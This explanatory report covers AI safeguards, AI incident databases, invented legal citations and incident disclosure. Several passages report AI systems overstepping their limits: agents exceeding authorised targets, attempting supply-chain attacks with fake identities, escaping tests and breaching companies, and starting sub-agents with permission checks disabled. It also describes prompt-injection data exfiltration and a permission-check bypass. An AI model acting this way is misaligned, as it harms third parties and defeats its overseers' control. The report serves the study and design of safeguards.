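OpenAI now also trains models by rewarding them for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and it is building exercises to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's figures that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. That is a large improvement, but zero failures in, say, 100 runs would still be consistent with a true rate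 of 3%. In outside tests that Socket describes, Astra attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software and created fake identities.

OpenAI has since based the monitor for unauthorised actions in its public product, Astra, on the one it runs internally. Its framework requires safeguards for Astra even when only employees use it. Other developers have similar problems. Infosecurity Magazine, which published Maundrill's article, also reported that Claude had escaped a test and breached three companies, and that Meta had disclosed an incident of its own. On 23 July, two members of the US Congress cited the Hugging Face break-in when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be technically able to throttle their systems.

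### What permissions can guarantee

A permission enforced outside the model gives the same result whatever the model has read. If Copilot's answers had been unable to load anything from outside, no e-mail could have used an image to send data out. Training can't guarantee this, because we can't fully predict how a model will respond to new wording.

The guarantee covers only the routes that the permission closes. In both EchoLeak and the July incident, data or requests got out through a trusted service that had wider access than the program using it. An agent's real permissions therefore include whatever it can get other services to do, which a developer who checks only the agent's own settings will miss.

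The software that enforces permissions can also have flaws. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* describes a permission check that an attacker could bypass with a fake bot account. Anthropic fixed the flaw within four days of the report. Some permission checks also depend on the model's training, because the model can turn them off. According to the commentary on Anthropic's September card, Mythos 5.1 started additional agents with their permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01% of cases.

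Permissions are also a poor check on whether an action serves its purpose, so a permission that allows an agent's ordinary work will often allow its mistakes too. An agent allowed to delete old files can delete the wrong ones, and an agent allowed to write to clients can send one client another's contract. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved, though Cyera sells products to prevent such damage and so has an interest in a high count. Better training can make these mistakes less common.

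A permission can still limit the damage from each mistake. Suppose an agent controls a wallet holding $150,000 and resists prompt injection as well as Astra did in OpenAI's test. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has an 88% chance of emptying it. If the wallet's own software caps payments at $500 a day, the attacker can take at most that much each day, even with a wording that works every time.

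## How much recorded harm these safeguards could reach

Individual cases can show how a safeguard failed, but not how common each kind of harm is. Researchers study that using public databases of AI incidents, which draw mostly on news reports. Li and colleagues took 499 incidents involving generative AI from two of them, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. Two of the researchers coded the incidents by hand and could record several causes for each.

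Malicious use was the most common cause, with 198 incidents (40%). The way developers collected or used data was second (86), followed by undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), such as a student handing in a chatbot's essay. Hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact, contributed to 56 incidents. Weakness against adversarial prompts, such as jailbreaks, contributed to 19, and safeguard failures contributed to only 13.

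Most incidents harmed people who weren't using the AI, such as someone whose face appears in a deepfake. Velázquez and colleagues (2024), by contrast, found that most of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds harmed the user and were not malicious. Li and colleagues think generative AI causes harm in different ways from older systems. But Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the incidents, which may explain part of the difference between the findings.

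Each incident counts once, however serious it was. Impersonation (108 incidents) and political manipulation (95) far outnumber cyberattacks (11) and deaths (5). A provider that set its priorities by these totals would work mainly on fake videos and hardly at all on conversations like Adam Raine's. Some of the recorded harms may not have happened. When a report didn't establish whether anyone was hurt, the coders assumed the worst case. For instance, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they coded the decision as a mistake without knowing whether it was.

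### Why 13 failures is not a failure rate

Thirteen incidents out of 499 is 2.6%, but this is a share of recorded incidents, not the rate at which safeguards fail. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of attempts that safeguards stopped, which a database of harms leaves out. The database would look the same whether the 13 failures came from 26 attempts, a failure rate of one half, or from 13,000, a rate of one in a thousand.

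In 218 of the incidents (44%), the AI produced only images, video or audio, and malicious use was the leading cause for each medium. Many tools that generate these media have few safeguards. When an unfiltered tool makes a deepfake on request, the incident counts as malicious use but is not one of the 13, because there was no safeguard to fail.

A reporter covering a scam often can't find out which tool the criminals used, let alone whether a filter checked their request. Li and colleagues suspect that problems with safeguards are underreported, partly because companies have no duty or incentive to disclose them.

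News coverage distorts the other counts too. Deepfakes of famous people attract attention, while employees who use a chatbot against company rules have reason to hide it. Both databases define an incident as a single event, so they tend to miss harm that builds up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot. A single entry can also combine several related harms that the press reported as one story, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Hoffmann, 2025).

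### Sorting the causes by what could act on them

The table matches the main causes in Li and colleagues' study with safeguards that could act on them. The counts come from the study, but the matching is a judgement.

| Cause | Incidents | What could act on it | When that would not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 | Refusals, filters, account monitoring | The user runs the model privately, or the request looks harmless |
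| Data collection and use | 86 | The developer's choice of training data | The developer has already trained the model |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 | Hidden marks in the output, disclosure rules | Nobody checks, or the user removes the mark |
| Hallucination | 56 | Accuracy training, retrieval, fact checks | No reliable source exists to check against |
| Output that doesn't suit its setting | 36 | Training, system prompt, testing | Nobody foresaw the setting |
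| Poor training data | 25 | The developer's choice of training data | Better data do not exist |
| Improper use, without proper review | 23 | Warnings, professional rules | The user ignores them |
| Adversarial prompts | 19 | Refusal training, classifiers, tool permissions | The attacker finds a new wording |
| Failure of a safeguard | 13 | A second, different safeguard | Both miss the same request |

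The share of incidents within a provider's reach depends heavily on which of these causes one counts. The published totals don't include how often each pair of causes occurred together, so most of the figures below are ranges. The figures assume that every incident has at least one recorded cause.

| What counts as within reach | Incidents | Share of 499 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the model, adversarial prompts and failed safeguards | 118 | 24% |
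| All of these, plus malicious use | 268–316 | 54–63% |
| All of these, plus malicious use and undisclosed use | 348–396 | 70–79% |

The share of the 499 recorded incidents that safeguards could reach depends on what providers should be responsible for. It is about a quarter if they should answer only for their models' mistakes, and three quarters if they should catch criminals and label everything their models produce.

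Malicious use makes the largest difference. The middle row assumes that some provider could have filtered every malicious user, which is generous. Li and colleagues suspect that most of the worst applications, such as "nudify" websites, run on open models. If only a quarter of the malicious incidents had gone through a service with working filters, the middle figure would fall to 34% at most.

Hoffmann classified a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database by how the harm came about. In 48 of them, she couldn't tell whether someone had misused an ordinary AI system or used one built to do harm. Only the developer of an ordinary system has a reason to add filters, so for nearly a quarter of the sample, the public record doesn't establish whether anyone who could have added a safeguard would have wanted to.

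The causes also rank differently in her sample. AI errors and malfunctions came first, with 89 incidents, because she included facial recognition, driver assistance and other systems that don't generate anything. In both studies, the leading cause of harm depends mostly on which systems were included.

### What the newer counts add

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify every report in the AI Incident Database. According to MIT, systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents. The share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell.

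If this trend reflects a real change in harm, filters and account checks on image and voice tools matter more than they did, and accuracy matters less. But the same trend could appear if journalists had lost interest in chatbots' mistakes.

The classifications are also uncertain. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers separately rated the severity of harm in ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed more on the legal risk level under the EU's AI Act, at 0.56. Four of the eight language models in the pilot agreed with the experts' final risk levels less often than chance would predict. After the team clarified the instructions, the best model matched the experts' agreement with each other, but the team tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them. A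 trend in the number of "severe" incidents therefore depends a good deal on which people or models rated them.

*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) studied what organisations did after an incident. The researchers had a language model search 9,705 news articles for these responses, and it found them in 6,893. The model then gave each of those articles up to five labels, starting from the MIT catalogue of recommended safeguards. Of the 23,994 labels, 9,629 (40%) were in categories that the catalogue lacked. These new categories cover withdrawing or restricting a product, legal action, financial remedies, and denying responsibility.

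The catalogue had no category for denial because it came from documents about what organisations ought to do. It also had no category for switching a product off, which is one of the few responses that work before anyone understands what went wrong. Air Canada, for example, suspended its chatbot after an incident that cost it US$482 in refund liability, plus legal costs.

Despite its title, the study counts responses without measuring whether they worked, so a denial counts as much as a repaired filter. It also counts by article, so an incident that fifty newspapers covered can count fifty times. The other 2,812 articles mention no response, but some of the organisations involved may have acted later or in private.

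### Invented citations in court filings

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for court decisions that support an argument, and it makes one up. A misuse detector would find nothing to flag, because the request, the answer and the account history all look like ordinary legal work. To catch the error, a safeguard would have to check whether the case exists.

Damien Charlotin, who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps the main list of such cases, which had reached 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate tracker for the UK reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

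Charlotin's quarterly figures for 2026 fall from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. He credits the decline largely to better models and tools. He may be right, but the recent figures are probably incomplete. The four figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the whole list at 712 on 29 December 2025, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older cases since then. If the third quarter of 2026 eventually grows by the same proportion, it will reach about 500 and the decline will disappear.

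Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database's American entries in October. Of 1,492 cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The database lists a payment above one dollar in only 158 of the lawyers' cases and a professional sanction in 116. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, though these sums can include the other side's legal fees.

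In a typical recent order, a Delaware judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). In one of the harsher cases, a New York judge ended the case as a sanction and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). Judges often punish lawyers more for covering up the error than for making it. In a case where a lawyer paid $2,500, the appeals court wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

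These numbers don't measure how often AI invents a case. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the list doesn't cover all fake citations. One is listed only if an opponent or judge notices it and a court writes about it. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

Scientific papers are easier to audit, because software can check whether a reference exists without anyone complaining first. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025 alone. Moderators of preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them. An invented reference in a paper may do less damage than one in a court filing, but the audit shows how many errors can go unreported. Only 13 of Li and colleagues' 499 incidents are coded as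 harm to due process.

### What can catch an invented citation

Many specialised legal tools use retrieval, in which software first finds real documents and the model then writes its answer from them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17–33% in such tools. The researchers counted answers that misstated the law or cited a real source that didn't support the claim, as well as fake citations, so the rates don't show how often the tools invented sources. Models have improved greatly since the study, which makes its figures a poor guide to how often today's tools go wrong.

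The tools can still fail. In April 2026 an American appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, an AI tool from Thomson Reuters, the owner of the legal research service Westlaw. The court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted companies. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the lawyers and others whom courts caught were most often using chatbots. But the database doesn't name the tool in about four fifths of the American lawyers' cases, so nobody can use the database to compare products.

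Inventing a case is the most obvious mistake, but a model can also invent a quotation from a real case or describe a real case wrongly.

| Safeguard | Where it acts | Invented case | Invented quotation from a real case | Real case described wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy training | Model | Makes it rarer | Makes it rarer | Makes it rarer |
| Retrieval | System | Prevents it if the tool can cite only what it found | Helps, if the model copies exactly | Helps, but the model can misread |
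| Automatic citation check | System, or a separate tool | Catches it | Catches it if the check compares the wording | Usually misses it |
| A person reading the decision | Outside the product | Catches it | Catches it | Usually catches it |

Accuracy training helps everyone who uses the model, but even a low error rate adds up over many citations. If a model invents one citation in 200, a filing with 20 citations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one invented citation. Cutting the error rate to one in 2,000 reduces that chance to about 1%. But as mistakes become rarer, people may stop looking for them. Hoffmann describes how people treat a machine's output as more objective than it is. For example, voice-recognition software flagged 97% of recordings from an English test as suspicious, and human reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid.

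A warning depends on the same human attention. It can help someone who doesn't know that chatbots invent things, such as a Canadian lawyer who said she hadn't realised ChatGPT could do so. But it leaves all the checking to the user, and a self-represented person may not know where to look up a case.

An automatic check avoids this weakness by extracting each citation and looking it up in a database of court records. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes free tools for this from the Free Law Project, a non-profit. A chatbot provider could run a similar check before showing an answer, and mark or remove any case it couldn't find. The check would sometimes flag a real but obscure decision, but the user would lose only the time needed to look it up. The check would be especially useful to people without lawyers, who account for most of the recorded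 incidents and are the least likely to have a legal research subscription.

Court rules mostly put pressure on lawyers, who can lose their licences for ignoring them. People who represent themselves may never have heard of the rules. One American state now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate, UNC Law Library reports. One federal appeals court considered and rejected a rule requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI, while another imposed certification for two years on a firm it had sanctioned. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, observes that the problem has persisted despite judges' orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

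Rules and training also don't guarantee that anyone reads the decisions. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who headed a subcommittee on AI at his firm, which had written rules for using the technology and had trained over 200 staff. He cited real cases but included quotations that didn't exist. When he learned of the error, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. A tool that checked only whether the cases existed would have passed both versions of his filing.

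### Why companies publish so few incidents

Providers could answer many of the questions that public databases can't, because they know which model a user reached, which filters ran and what they did. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains why providers seldom share this information. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records, but few have done so in the eight years since he began the work.

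He identifies legal liability as the main obstacle. A person suing for damages has to establish harm, and a company's honest internal account of how its product hurt someone could help them do that. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar suits pending. An AI company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that a detailed incident report would help future plaintiffs more than it would help the company's engineers.

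Companies still collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in a model. He advises them to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This would probably make individual products safer, and companies are more likely to do it than to publish everything. But it wouldn't help competitors avoid the same mistakes or help outsiders estimate how often a filter fails. Aviation, McGregor's example, became safer because people could report failures without expecting punishment, and the system that received the reports was designed to prevent further failures.

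Governments have done little to collect the missing information. The EU's AI Act and California's AI safety law, SB 53, require companies to report only the most serious or safety-critical incidents. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the terms and begin with voluntary reporting. McGregor recommends starting with security incidents, because governments already collect data on software flaws and companies object less to reporting them. Hoffmann wants mandatory reports that include details of the AI system involved, which would help with cases like the 48 she couldn't classify.

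Companies' disclosures so far fit McGregor's explanation. Anthropic described the espionage campaign in which hackers used Claude, and OpenAI gave a detailed chronology of its models' break-in at Hugging Face. Both were security incidents, but most of what the public knows about Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT comes from a lawsuit. If providers are more open about break-ins than about injuries to their users, outsiders will learn much more about the safeguards against break-ins than about those meant to protect users.

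Near misses are even harder to find, because there is no victim to complain or sue. When the last of three checks catches a dangerous request, it prevents the harm, but the first two checks have still failed, and engineers at other companies could learn from that. OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission in May and June 2026, weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The company disclosed those warnings only after the break-in, too late for anyone else running similar tests that summer to act on them.
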